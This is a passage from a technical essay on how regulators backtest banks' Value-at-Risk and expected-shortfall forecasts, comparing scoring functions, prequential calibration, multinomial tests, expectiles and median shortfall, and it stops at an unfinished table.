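The absolute test rejects the two worst models and passes the other eight, including several that make a wrong assumption about the shocks. Among the models that pass, a higher p-value does not indicate a better model. The perfect forecaster has the lowest p-value of the eight, and a model that wrongly assumes Student t shocks has the highest, 0.995. The joint score ranks the perfect forecaster first, followed by the three skewed-t models, which make the right assumption.

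A bank that tuned its model to an absolute test could end up with a worse model. In one of Nolde and Ziegel's simulations, a forecaster who knew the process generating the losses had exceptions to its 99% VaR on 1.08% of 5,000 days. A forecaster who simply read VaR off the last 1,000 losses had exceptions on 0.96% of days, which is closer to the 1% target. But the first forecaster had the better average VaR score, 0.0275 against 0.0302 (lower is better). Nolde and Ziegel worry that absolute tests encourage banks to look for the model that requires the least capital and still passes.

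But 5,000 days is 20 years, and supervisors look at only one year. When Nolde and Ziegel repeated the comparison 1,000 times with 250 days, the perfect forecaster had a lower joint score than each of the seven strongest rivals in only 71% to 74% of years. In one calm year they show, the perfect forecaster came last of ten and the all-normal model, which badly understates risk, came first. They estimate that reasonably stable rankings need at least about 1,000 days.

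These percentages also imply that the formal test would rarely reach a verdict. If T is roughly normal, a model that beats its reference in 72% of years lands in the green zone in only about 15% of years. A bank with a perfect model would fail to prove it superior to a competent reference in about six years out of seven. If the supervisor bore the burden of proof instead, a competent model would avoid the red zone just as often against a perfect reference. When both models are good, the choice of null hypothesis would therefore decide most cases.

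Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, simulated Diebold-Mariano tests with consistent scores for VaR and ES. The tests had little power against models that understate risk at the most extreme levels, which is the error that matters most to a supervisor.

### Which score to use

As with VaR alone, two valid joint scores can disagree about imperfect models. Nolde and Ziegel also tried a joint score with square roots in place of the logarithm:

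S(v, e, L) = [max(L − v, 0) + α × (v + e)] / (2√e)

The all-Student model's ES is far too high, and the all-normal model's is far too low. In the 250-day comparison, the all-Student model beat the all-normal model in 84% of years under the logarithmic score but in only 53% under the square-root score.

The formulas explain at least part of this. When the VaR forecast is right, the square-root score gives the same penalty for forecasting twice the true ES as for forecasting half of it. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for forecasting half is about 60% larger than for forecasting twice. Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much more heavily to penalize understating risk than overstating it, which is as much a policy decision as a statistical one.

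Nolde and Ziegel prefer the logarithmic score because changing the currency, or counting in thousands instead of millions, shifts every score by the same amount and leaves all comparisons unchanged, and because the test remains valid for heavier-tailed losses. Fissler (2018), in *The Elicitation Problem*, adds that whoever runs the comparison should tell the forecasters in advance which score it will use.

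Two models can also be compared on all the joint scores at once. Ziegel's slides show that every joint score is a weighted combination of simple ones. Each simple score for ES has a limit h. The penalty is zero if the ES forecast is above h, and otherwise it is the realised ES for the day minus h. A further term is the same for every forecaster. It is as if a manager allowed a position only when its forecast ES was within the limit, and was then penalised for any risk above it. A Murphy diagram plots the average difference in score between two models at every limit. A model that is ahead at all of them, and on the matching set of scores for VaR, wins whichever joint score the supervisor picks.

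Nolde and Ziegel point out that in earlier studies of real data, one forecast almost never dominated another in this sense, so a regulator would usually still have to choose.

Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Discussion of “Elicitability and backtesting”*, suggest scoring the forecast of the whole loss distribution instead, with extra weight on the upper tail. They found that this distinguished better between competing methods at levels up to 95%, below the 97.5% that regulators use for ES.

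### What a score leaves out

A poor joint score doesn't show whether the VaR or the ES forecast caused it, a problem that Nolde and Ziegel acknowledge and leave open. Like any score, it also doesn't show the direction of the error, so a bank that overstates its risk can end up in the red zone alongside one that understates it.

Separating a score into parts helps somewhat. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) provides tests for three components, and its method covers means and quantiles, and therefore VaR. Miscalibration is the part of the score that a simple correction of the forecasts would remove. Discrimination is how well the corrected forecasts distinguish risky days from safe ones, and uncertainty is how hard the losses themselves are to predict. In Scenario B, the crude model has no miscalibration, but it also has no discrimination because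 it forecasts the same figure every day. An absolute test checks only for miscalibration, so it passes the crude model.

Nolde and Ziegel propose using both kinds of test. The bank's model first has to pass an absolute test, which can show the direction of an error, and is then compared with the reference model. The two stages can disagree. On 10,920 days of returns on the NASDAQ Composite, a US share index, one of their absolute tests rejected the model that the square-root score ranked first, with a p-value of 0.015. The best of six imperfect models can still be detectably wrong, so a regulator would need a rule for such cases.

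### Finding a reference model

Fissler and colleagues hoped to compare banks' models with an agreed standardised approach. Nolde and Ziegel point out that the existing one can't serve as a benchmark because it turns positions into a capital figure without forecasting VaR or ES, so there is nothing to score. They suggest a reference model that estimates current volatility, rescales past shocks to match it and calculates VaR and ES from the result.

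A reference model is easy to build for a share index and harder for a trading book. The bank's positions change every day, so a good reference has to revalue today's positions under past market moves, and the bank owns the systems that can do this. A supervisor could instead build the reference from the bank's past trading results, much as O'Brien and Szerszeń built their benchmarks, but this reference would miss a sudden change in the bank's positions.

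The strength of the reference largely determines the outcome. The informed model in Scenario A reaches the green zone in 87% of years because its rival ignores day-to-day changes. Against the competent rivals in the realistic contest, a perfect model would reach it in about 15%. A weak reference would make green easy to reach, while a strong one would leave nearly all banks in amber. A green result is also only relative to the reference, so a bank that understates ES by 20% can get one if the reference understates it by 40%.

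Kratz (2017), in *Discussion of “Elicitability and backtesting”*, says that the stability of the score differences is an important practical issue. The test treats the average difference as an estimate of a lasting gap between the models. But a model that reacts slowly may score better than its rival for years in a calm market and then much worse in a crisis, so the sign of the average can depend on whether the record includes the crisis.

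## The case for judging forecasts only by their record

An absolute back-test checks whether a risk model is correct. Mark Davis, a mathematician at Imperial College London, doubted that this question means much for a trading book. Karl Popper held that a statement is meaningful only if some evidence could show it to be false, and a claim about a single day's loss distribution does not meet that standard. Davis therefore proposed asking instead whether the model does the job the bank built it for. Weather forecasters have worked this way for decades.

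### Rain forecasts

Davis (2015), in *Prequential Elicitability*, illustrates the method with 14 days of rain forecasts, grouped by the probability that the forecaster gave:

| Forecast chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 40% | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first, and a good forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Fourteen days are far too few to judge (even if the 50% forecasts are right, two days out of two will be wet a quarter of the time). But Davis also shows the diagram for a forecaster in Chicago who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976, about 200 for each probability, and thinks that nobody could see it and doubt the forecaster's skill. The diagram doesn't show whether the forecast for any particular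 day was right, but judging the forecaster doesn't require that.

A VaR forecaster works with a fixed probability, α, and chooses the event by naming the loss, whereas a rain forecaster assigns a probability to a fixed event, rain.

Judging forecasts by their record only works if forecasts and outcomes keep arriving. Davis compares the capital calculation, with its very high confidence levels and stress scenarios, to the design of a flood barrier, where engineers combine physics with sparse data and hope that no flood ever tests the result. The case for judging by the record therefore applies to daily forecasts inside the bank, at levels such as α = 0.05, where exceptions do occur.

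### Two principles

The theory behind this is prequential statistics, which Philip Dawid introduced in 1984. Dawid explains in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* that the word joins "predictive" or "probabilistic" to "sequential". Dawid and Vovk state the theory's two principles in *Prequential probability*.

The weak prequential principle is that a check on a forecaster should use only the forecasts they issued and the outcomes that followed. It excludes the method behind the forecasts and the forecasts that method would have given if events had gone differently.

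Under the strong prequential principle, if outcomes follow the forecaster's probabilities, a check's statistical behaviour, such as its rate of false alarms, should not depend on what those probabilities are, at least in a long record.

A reasonable-looking test can break the strong principle. Dawid and Vovk describe two forecasters. One believes that each day's value is half of the previous day's plus random noise, and the other believes that every value after the first varies independently around 2. Suppose that the value turns out to be 4 every day. Both forecasters then issue the same forecasts throughout, since half of 4 is 2. But a test that measures how surprising the last value was, given what each model implied before the record began, produces a p-value of 0.00027 for the first forecaster and 0.023 for the second, even though their forecasts and outcomes were identical.

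Counting VaR exceptions satisfies both principles. The count needs only forecasts and losses, and it follows the binomial distribution whatever the portfolio or the market. The ES tests do less well if the bank reports only VaR and ES, because their false-alarm rates depend on the shape of the unreported tail. This dependence is slight for Z2 and heavy for the ridge test.

Davis points out that elicitability itself doesn't satisfy the weak principle. Its definition compares expected scores under the true distribution, which nobody observes. Applying the idea to a record requires a version that refers only to realised numbers.

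### What calibration requires

Davis builds this version from identification functions. Let x be the forecast on day k, L the loss on that day and V the identification function. A statistic is calibrated for a class of processes if, whenever the forecasts are right,

(1/b) × Σ V(x, L) → 0

as the number of days n grows, for every process in the class. Here b is a scale that grows without limit and is known a day ahead. If a bank's scaled total stays away from zero, its forecasts can't have been right under any process in the class.

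A small total is stronger evidence when the class of processes is wider and b grows more slowly. With b = n², even a bank with an exception every day would pass, because its total is −0.975n, which tends to zero when divided by n².

For VaR, the class can include almost everything. The proof uses ranks, as the Z3 test does, but takes each loss's rank (the probability of a loss at least that large) from the true distribution for that day. If the distributions are continuous, the ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, however much the distributions change from day to day. The loss exceeds the true VaR exactly when its rank is below α, so exceptions are independent events with probability α. The total of the identification function is αn minus the number of exceptions.

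A classical theorem, the law of the iterated logarithm, gives the size of the largest swings in such a total, which is about

√(2 × α(1 − α) × n × ln ln n)

For α = 0.025 and 10,000 days, this is a deviation of 33 exceptions from the expected 250. Any b that grows faster than √(n ln ln n) therefore works. Davis requires nothing else of the process that generates the losses. As he acknowledges, the result concerns the infinitely long run, so no finite record can strictly contradict it. In practice, one checks how often exceptions occur and whether they seem independent.

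### Why averages are harder

The same proof doesn't work for the mean, because the true mean doesn't have the same rank every day. A normally distributed loss exceeds its mean with probability 50%, but the loss on the position that loses 10 million one time in ten exceeds its mean with probability 10%.

The result itself can fail, not just its proof, as an artificial example shows. Starting on day 2, a position independently loses k² million on day k with probability 1/k², and otherwise loses nothing. The mean loss is 1 million every day, and a forecaster correctly says so. The chance that no large loss ever happens is (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × ..., which equals one half. In that case the record shows a forecast of 1 million and a loss of zero every day, and a rival who forecast zero looks perfect. If a little random noise is added to each loss to make the distributions continuous,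 correct VaR forecasts still have exceptions on 2.5% of days, whether or not a large loss ever happens.

So a calibration result for means has to exclude some processes. Davis scales the total error by the sum of the squared forecast errors and proves that the result tends to zero under three conditions:

- Each day's loss has a finite variance.
- The daily variances add up to infinity over time.
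- The squared errors in the record don't shrink to a negligible share of those accumulated variances.

The example breaks the last condition. If no disaster has occurred by day 250, the squared errors add up to 249 and the variances to 5.2 million. A supervisor can calculate the 249 from the record but not the 5.2 million, which comes from disasters that didn't happen.

Dawid and Vovk prove that if outcomes can't go beyond a fixed limit, the average error of correct mean forecasts tends to zero under any process. Their example is temperature, measured in units of 1,000°C so that every reading falls between −1 and 1. The trouble with means therefore comes from losses that have no known limit, or a very distant one. A portfolio of shares bought without borrowing can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth 1 billion, a supervisor applying Hoeffding's inequality with that limit alone would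 need more than 400,000 years of daily losses to verify an ES forecast to within 5 million.

ES is affected because, once VaR is fixed, it depends on a mean. The ridge statistic R is the error in α × (e − v), the forecast of the mean excess over VaR. This is true even though VaR and ES are jointly elicitable.

The mean is elicitable, but it is still hard to monitor. On this view, a supervisor can check a forecast well when it depends little on the part of the tail that the data haven't reached, whether or not the statistic is elicitable. VaR at a moderate level doesn't depend on that part of the tail at all.

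### The part of the tail without data

Suppose that a bank can estimate VaR reliably down to a tail probability of 1%, but has too few data beyond that. Davis assumes a power law for the rest, in which the probability of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−κ). The number κ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With w for the VaR at 1%, the ES at α = 0.025 splits into two parts:

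e = known part + (0.01 / 0.025) × w × κ / (κ − 1)

If w is 10 million and VaR averages 8.5 million between the 2.5% and 1% levels, the known part is 5.1 million. The total depends on κ:

| Tail index κ | ES (millions) |
|---|---|
| 3.25 | 10.9 |
| 2.35 | 12.1 |
| 1.5 | 17.1 |
| 1.1 | 49.1 |

As κ approaches 1, ES grows without limit while every VaR the bank can check stays the same. Davis concludes that every ES estimate rests on assumptions about the tail that no finite data set can verify.

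Davis estimated the first two values of κ from weekly returns on the FTSE 100, an index of large UK companies. He found a κ of 2.35 for falls and 3.25 for rises, so doubling the size of a fall makes it about five times rarer, and doubling the size of a rise makes it about nine times rarer. He warns against reading too much into these figures, since the returns don't all come from one distribution. In the table, the difference between them changes ES by only about a tenth. The argument is right that the data put no upper bound on ES, but this becomes alarming only for tails much heavier than the ones he measured.

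The tail can also change while VaR stays the same. Davis simulated 10,000 returns with a constant 99% VaR and a tail index that switched at random between 3.0, for about three quarters of the time, and 2.2. Estimates of the index from windows of 5,000 returns ranged from 2.53 to 3.44. When the tail was heavy, the true ES at the 1% level was 1.83 times VaR, but these estimates imply between 1.41 and 1.65 times. An ES based on them would have been 10% to 23% too low when the risk was greatest. Counting exceptions could not have revealed the error, because VaR was right throughout.

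### A forecaster with no model

Davis then tried to show how little is needed for a good VaR record. He used the second-largest of the last 20 returns as his forecast of the level that next week's FTSE 100 return would exceed with probability 10%. This is the upper tail, the lighter of the two, where exceptions are losses for someone who has bet against the index. Returns exceeded the forecast in about 9% of weeks. If the returns were independent draws from one distribution, the expected rate would be 2/21, or 9.5%.

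To correct the shortfall, he added a feedback term equal to 1.2 times the gap between the frequency of exceptions so far and 10%. For example, if exceptions have occurred in 10.5% of weeks, the forecast rises by 0.6 percentage points. The table shows, in percentage points, the largest gap between the running frequency and 10% from each starting point to week 1,500, and the standard deviation the frequency would have at the starting point if exceptions were independent.

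| From week | Largest gap from 10% | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.22 | 4.24 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 3.00 |
| 250 | 0.53 | 1.90 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 1.34 |

The frequency of exceptions stayed close to 10% even through the financial crisis. Exceptions also looked independent over the whole record, with two in a row in 1.00% of cases, the rate expected under independence. By comparison, Davis cites a study of more than 30 years of daily NASDAQ returns that found most established VaR methods inadequate.

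The frequency is too close to 10% to be good evidence of skill. A forecaster who knew the true 10% level every week would typically have a frequency 1.3 percentage points away from 10% after 500 weeks, while this forecaster's was never more than 0.33 points away from week 500 on. Feedback pulls the frequency towards its target whether or not the individual forecasts are good.

A simpler feedback rule makes the reason clear. Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, describe a rule that raises VaR at once after an exception and lowers it very slightly after any other day. In its sharpest form, the forecast changes each day by c × (I − α), where I is 1 on a day with an exception and 0 otherwise. Adding up the changes over n days, with N exceptions, gives

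last forecast − first forecast = c × (N − αn)

If c is 4 million, the first forecast is 9 million and the forecast after 1,000 days is between 0 and 20 million, the number of exceptions must be within three of the expected 25, whatever the market did. A perfect forecaster's count would typically differ from 25 by about five.

### The nonsense forecaster

A forecaster who only wants to pass can ignore the market and issue forecasts that are all far from correct. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, give the example of a 99% VaR forecaster who reports an absurdly high figure for 99 days, then an absurdly low one for a single day, and repeats. At α = 0.025, the forecaster could announce a VaR of 1 billion on 39 days and of minus 1 billion (a certain gain of at least a billion) on the 40th. Exceptions would then occur only on every 40th day, so there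 would be six in 250 days, every year.

The regular spacing might reveal this, but Davis describes a variant, which he credits to Engle and Manganelli, in which the forecaster picks the low figure at random with probability α each day. Exceptions are then independent and have exactly the right probability, so the forecaster passes the exception count, Christoffersen's test for clusters and Davis's own independence test as often as a perfect forecaster does.

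This is worse than the case of the crude forecaster who always reported the long-run ES. The long-run ES was the right forecast for someone who knew only the long-run distribution, but the nonsense forecast isn't right for anybody, whatever they know.

Comparing the forecasts with the exceptions reveals part of the defect, because exceptions happen on every day with a low forecast and on no other day. Holzmann and Eulert state the general condition that a VaR forecast is right, given some information, exactly when exceptions have probability α and are independent of that information, including the forecast itself. Engle and Manganelli base a test on this requirement. The nonsense forecaster fails once the test includes the forecast, but somebody has to decide which other information to include, and that choice has no natural limit.

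Among forecasters who pass, Davis suggests preferring the one whose forecasts respond more to recent data. The nonsense forecaster's response is practically zero, while that of the 20-week rule is close to one. He leaves the idea for future work. Its weakness is that if the risk really is constant, the best forecast is constant too and doesn't respond to recent data.

### Exposing nonsense with a score

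A scoring function does better because it penalises the distance between forecast and loss. Suppose losses are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 million. A forecaster who reports the true VaR of 1.96 million has an average VaR score of 0.058. A nonsense forecaster who reports 5 million on 39 days and −5 million on the 40th scores about 0.125 on each of the 39 days and 4.875 on the 40th. The average is 0.244, about four times as bad. More extreme forecasts score even worse.

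Davis ran this comparison on the FTSE 100 returns. The nonsense forecaster used 6% and −6%, and nearly all weekly returns fall roughly between these values. The feedback forecaster had a much better average score in each of 1,000 overlapping windows of 500 weeks. The comparison uses only forecasts and outcomes, so it satisfies the weak principle, but it needs a second forecaster.

The score also separates forecasters who are both right but know different amounts, as it did with the informed and crude forecasters. Holzmann and Eulert explain that the frequency of exceptions can't do this, because for any correct one-day forecast it varies around α by the same amount, however much the forecaster knows. They simulated returns whose volatility rises after large moves, and compared a fixed long-run VaR with one based on current volatility. With suitable scaling, the average score of a correct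 VaR forecast equals the average ES. For one-day forecasts at α = 0.01, the average score was 3.63 for the fixed VaR and 2.51 for the one based on current volatility, a reduction of 31%. At α = 0.2 the reduction was only 4%. Today's volatility is little help in predicting the market three months from now, and for forecasts 66 days ahead at α = 0.01 the reduction was 2%, which could easily have been chance.

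However, comparing average scores makes the tail matter again. Davis admits that the comparison has no rigorous justification without extra assumptions about the process. Dawid and Vovk's proof that a correct forecaster can't fall ever further behind a rival covers only penalties with an upper limit. The usual VaR score has no such limit, because the penalty grows with the loss.

A comparison of two ES forecasts can depend on whether a single enormous loss happens to fall within the record, because the joint score for VaR and ES counts the excess over VaR in full. Comparisons of VaR forecasts can avoid this problem. The VaR score stays valid if one applies any strictly increasing function g to both the forecast and the loss, and g can level off so that even a gigantic loss adds only a limited penalty.

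## The case for testing or adopting a different statistic

A supervisor can also avoid testing ES. One way is to keep ES in the capital rule but test several VaR forecasts from the same model as a stand-in. Another is to replace ES in the capital rule with an elicitable statistic.

### Four quantiles in place of ES

ES is an average of VaRs. If v(u) is the VaR at tail probability u, then

e = (1/α) × ∫ v(u) du, for u from 0 to α

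Emmer and colleagues replace the integral with four points:

e ≈ ¼ × [v(α) + v(0.75α) + v(0.5α) + v(0.25α)]

At α = 0.025, the four tail probabilities are 2.5%, 1.875%, 1.25% and 0.625%. If the bank's VaR forecasts pass a back-test at all four levels, Emmer and colleagues would consider the ES forecast from the same model reliable too. The method needs no simulation or stored distributions.

In the example with 200 scenarios, the four VaRs are 9, 12, 14 and 18 million. Their average is 13.25 million, while ES is 17 million. The average tends to underestimate ES because each VaR is the smallest loss in its quarter of the tail. For a normal distribution the gap is only 6%.

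A bigger problem is that the four VaRs don't depend on the size of losses beyond the highest one. The worst loss could rise from 31 to 131 million without changing any of them. Emmer and colleagues therefore add the condition that someone inspects the top 0.25% of observed losses by hand, which amounts to less than one day a year.

### Counting losses in bands

Four separate tests would give four chances of a false alarm. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, combine them into one. The VaR forecasts at N levels divide the possible losses into one band for days without an exception and N tail bands that each have probability α/N. If the forecasts are right, the numbers of days in the bands follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. As with the exception count, this distribution doesn't depend on the portfolio.

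The simplest version is Pearson's chi-squared test, which adds up over all the bands

(observed days − expected days)² / expected days

The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, provides an example. Kratz and colleagues back-tested a model that tracked changes in volatility but assumed normally distributed shocks. Merging their eight tail bands for 1992 to 1995 into four gives this:

| Band (tail probability) | Expected days | Observed days | Contribution |
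|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 985.7 | 984 | 0.00 |
| 2.5% to 1.875% | 6.3 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 1.875% to 1.25% | 6.3 | 3 | 1.74 |
| 1.25% to 0.625% | 6.3 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Below 0.625% | 6.3 | 16 | 14.83 |

The model had 27 exceptions at the 97.5% level, close to the expected 25, so the number of exceptions at that level does not indicate a problem. But 16 of the 27 were in the most extreme band. The test statistic, summed across the bands, is 18.3, and a correct model would produce a value above 9.5 only 5% of the time.

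Kratz and colleagues turn the result into a traffic light using the Basel probabilities. With four levels, amber starts at 9.5 and red at 23.5, so this model would be amber. One drawback compared with Basel's light is that squaring the deviations hides the direction of the error. A bank with no exceptions in 1,000 days would score 25.6 and get a red light for being too cautious.

### How many levels

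To measure power, Kratz and colleagues simulated a bank that assumes normal losses when the true losses have the same variance but heavier tails. The 97.5% VaR is nearly the same, at 1.96 standard deviations for the normal distribution, 1.99 for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and 1.84 for one with three. But true ES exceeds the bank's forecast by 17% with five degrees of freedom and by 24% with three.

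The table shows the percentage of times two versions of the test rejected the bank's model over 1,000 days. The Nass test adjusts Pearson's test for bands with few expected days. The likelihood-ratio test fits a two-parameter curve to the band counts and checks whether the curve differs from the forecast.

| Levels | Nass, false alarms | Nass, 5 d.f. | Nass, 3 d.f. | Likelihood ratio, 5 d.f. | Likelihood ratio, 3 d.f. |
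|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 26.1 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 39.5 | 54.1 | 46.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 46.2 | 60.3 | 61.8 | 87.7 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 48.6 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 93.2 |
| 64 | 5.1 | 43.8 | 54.7 | 80.5 | 96.8 |

The Nass test begins to lose power only after about 16 levels. The likelihood-ratio test keeps gaining power as levels are added, probably because it estimates two parameters however many bands there are. Emmer and colleagues had expected power to fall as the number of levels rose. Pearson's unadjusted test becomes unreliable with many levels, and with 64 it rejects a correct model 12% of the time. Kratz and colleagues recommend four or eight levels, and find that two, the number in the Basel desk-level tests, are not enough.

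The single level in the table is 97.5%, where these models are hardest to tell apart. The best one-level test in the study, a one-sided count at 99%, rejects 33% and 22% of the time, so testing four levels still works better over 1,000 days. Over 250 days, the period supervisors use, the Nass test with four levels does slightly worse than the one-sided count.

A simpler test would have achieved some of the gain on real data. For 2008 to 2011, the test with eight levels rejected a model with Student t shocks that narrowly passed the exception count at 99%. But that model had 48 exceptions at the 97.5% level, nearly twice the expected 25, so an exception count at 97.5% would have rejected it too.

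Testing at more levels helps detect a model with the wrong tail, but hardly helps detect one that reacts wrongly to changes in volatility. In another simulation over 1,000 days, going from one level to four raised the Nass test's power against a model with normal shocks from 11% to 49%. Against a model that had the right kind of shocks but based its volatility only on the previous day's return, power fell from 34% to 31%. The test ignores the order of the days, which matters because slow reaction to changes in volatility was a large part of what went wrong at banks in 2008.

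*Multinomial Backtesting of Distortion Risk Measures* (2022) extends the method to a wider family of risk measures that includes both VaR and ES.

### Using the whole tail

As the number of levels grows, the bands become so narrow that the test in effect uses each loss's exact rank, as Z3 does. Since 2013, US banks have had to report an equivalent probability to their regulators for every trading day. From it, a regulator can work out whether the day was an exception at any level without seeing the bank's model.

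Costanzino and Curran's test gives each day a score of zero if there is no exception and (α − rank)/α if there is one. At α = 0.025, a loss with a rank of 0.5% scores 0.8. If the model is correct, the average score on exception days is one half, so the expected total over 250 days is 3.125, with a standard deviation of 1.43. These figures don't depend on the shape of the tail, so the supervisor doesn't need to run simulations.

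*Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2017) shows that Costanzino and Curran's test, a similar one by Du and Escanciano, and the ordinary exception count all belong to one class. Each test adds up exceptions across levels, using weights the user chooses. The exception count puts all the weight on one level, while Costanzino and Curran's test spreads it evenly over the tail.

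A test with a single set of weights can miss a wrong tail for the same reason as Z2. Gordy and McNeil simulated 750 days of t-distributed losses with five degrees of freedom, for a bank that assumed normal losses with the same variance. With even weights between the 95% and 99.5% levels, the test rejected the bank's model in 6.4% of cases, barely more than the 5% false-alarm rate. The true distribution produces fewer moderate exceptions than the bank's model predicts and more extreme ones, and these differences cancel in the test. Applying two sets of weights together, one rising towards the extreme and one falling, raised the rejection rate to 45%.

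Gordy and McNeil advise against choosing weights for statistical power alone. Tests that concentrate on extreme levels are often the most powerful, but their results can depend on one or two days. Gordy and McNeil would prefer that regulators choose weights according to which errors matter most. When they tested the models of ten bank trading portfolios, the choice of weights materially affected some results.

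These tests don't depend on the tail's shape because they ignore the amount of money lost. A day's score can't exceed 1, however large the loss. Gordy and McNeil state that they test the forecast distribution rather than the risk measure, and argue that a good forecast of the whole tail may matter even more than ES, which is computed from that forecast.

In *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, Steven Kou and Xianhua Peng call tests of the distribution "indirect" because a rejection doesn't show that the expected shortfall figure was wrong. A model can get the distribution of losses within the tail wrong and still get their average right.

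### Expectiles

If the problem with ES is that it isn't elicitable, regulators could look for a measure that is. Many would also want the replacement to be coherent. A coherent measure is subadditive, meaning that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. It also never falls when losses grow, doubles when a position doubles, and rises by 1 million when a certain loss of 1 million is added. Ziegel proved that among measures that depend only on the loss distribution, only expectiles are both coherent and elicitable.

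Newey and Powell introduced expectiles in 1987. The expectile x at level τ, a number between 0.5 and 1, is the solution of

τ × E[max(L − x, 0)] = (1 − τ) × E[max(x − L, 0)]

If x is the capital held against the position, the left side is τ times the expected loss beyond that capital, and the right side is 1 − τ times the expected amount left over. For the position that loses 10 million with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is 5 million. The expected loss beyond 5 million is 0.5 million and the expected surplus is 4.5 million, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make the two sides equal. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the mean. For normal losses with mean zero, the expectile matches ES at α = 0.025 when τ is about 0.9986.

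The scoring function for the τ-expectile is a squared error, weighted by τ when the loss exceeds the forecast and by 1 − τ when it doesn't. Moving all the terms of the expectile's defining equation to one side gives an identification function that depends only on the forecast and the loss. A supervisor could therefore test expectile forecasts without a forecast of any other statistic.

The test would still be more complicated than counting exceptions because, as with the mean, judging whether a total is surprising requires knowing how widely the losses vary.

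The main objection concerns positions that always lose together. Suppose a share costs 100 and will be worth 80 with probability 0.1, 100 with probability 0.4 and 120 with probability 0.5. A call option, the right to buy the share at 100, costs 10. An investor who buys both has no hedge, because the option never gains when the share falls.

| Position | Loss at 80 | Loss at 100 | Loss at 120 | Expectile, τ = 0.9 | ES, α = 0.025 |
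|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 20 | 0 | −20 | 4.4 | 20 |
| Call | 10 | 10 | −10 | 8.0 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 10 | −30 | 9.6 | 30 |

The ES of the two together equals the sum of the separate figures, as it should. The separate expectiles add up to 12.4, but the expectile of the two together is 23% lower, which implies a diversification benefit that doesn't exist. Emmer and colleagues warn that expectiles can miss concentrations of risk in this way whenever positions move together but not in proportion.

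A regulator who wants a risk measure other than the mean has to give up subadditivity, additivity for positions that move together, or elicitability. VaR is not subadditive, expectiles are not additive for such positions, and ES is not elicitable. Emmer and colleagues point out that if expectiles were additive for these positions, they would be spectral risk measures, and the mean is the only elicitable spectral measure.

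Expectiles also depend on the size of possible gains. If the share in the example could rise to 140 instead of 120, its expectile would fall to −0.4, and the investor would need no capital against a 10% chance of losing 20. The effect is weaker when τ is close to 1, but a capital rule that lets large possible gains offset large possible losses would be hard to defend to the public.

### Median shortfall

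Kou and Peng would give up subadditivity and use median shortfall instead of ES. Median shortfall is the median of the tail losses, 14 million in the 200 scenarios. It equals the VaR at α/2, so for the worst 2.5% of losses it is the VaR at 1.25%. It is elicitable, and a supervisor can test it by counting exceptions.

Kou and Peng support the choice with a theorem based on axioms that David Schmeidler proposed for decisions under uncertainty. Under the main axiom, if three positions all move together and the first is less risky than the second, it stays less risky after both are mixed in the same proportion with the third. Among risk measures that satisfy the axioms, only the mean and VaR are elicitable.

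They also argue that ES depends too much on the choice of model. They fitted two models to daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 2012, one with normal shocks and one with Student t shocks, and forecast the next day's risk for a $1 million portfolio. At α = 0.025, ES was $20,586 under the normal model and $22,690 under the t model, a difference of 10%. Median shortfall was $19,715 and $20,826, a difference of 6%. If two reasonable models differ this much, capital depends partly on which one the bank prefers. Median shortfall's advantage shrinks further out in the tail. At α = 0.005, the gap between the two models was only 29% wider for ES than for median shortfall, compared with 89% at α = 0.025.

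Single observations also affect ES more, as Cont, Deguest and Scandolo showed in 2010. If the bank adds one scenario with a loss of 100 million to its 200 scenarios, ES rises from 17 to 34.9 million, while median shortfall rises from 14 to 18 million.

The sensitivity of ES is a fault if the 100 million is a typing error, but if it is a real loss, a measure that hardly moves fails to reflect the most important fact in the data. Emmer and colleagues take the second view, since very large losses do occur in finance and insurance and aren't usually errors of measurement. They add that ES, VaR and expectiles are all stable when the errors are small and spread over the data.

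Median shortfall is a VaR, so it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond its own quantile. In its defence, Kou and Peng point out that ES can also fail to reveal large losses. If one in five losses on exception days is 33 million and the rest are 13 million, ES is 17 million. It is also 17 million if one in 250 is 1,013 million and the rest are 13 million. The example is correct but a weak defence, because median shortfall is 13 million in both cases. It would still be 13 million if the one-in-five loss rose from 33 to 133 million, whereas ES would rise to 37 million.

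Kou and Peng argue that VaR is subadditive in most relevant cases, and that a well-known counterexample disappears at levels above 98%. They also doubt that mergers always reduce risk, citing Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch in 2008. The earlier example of two bonds disappears at α/2 = 0.0125, since each bond then has a VaR of 100. But it returns if each bond defaults with probability 1% instead of 2%, so a trader could recreate it by choosing slightly safer bonds.

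At α = 0.025, median shortfall is the 98.75% VaR, so the proposal would return to VaR at a slightly less strict level than the 99% VaR that the Basel Committee had decided to replace.

Kou and Peng also object to comparing ES forecasts with a joint score. In their example, a bank with the right VaR understates ES by as much as 45% and still scores better than a benchmark that has the right ES but understates VaR by the same percentage. This result depends on the score they used. With the logarithmic score that Nolde and Ziegel recommend, the bank scores worse, as it should.

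### What the mismatch costs

Suppose a desk with the 200 scenarios also sells disaster insurance that has a 0.1% chance each day of costing it 500 million. The table compares the measures, ignoring the premium and assuming the desk otherwise breaks even on average.

| Measure (millions) | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
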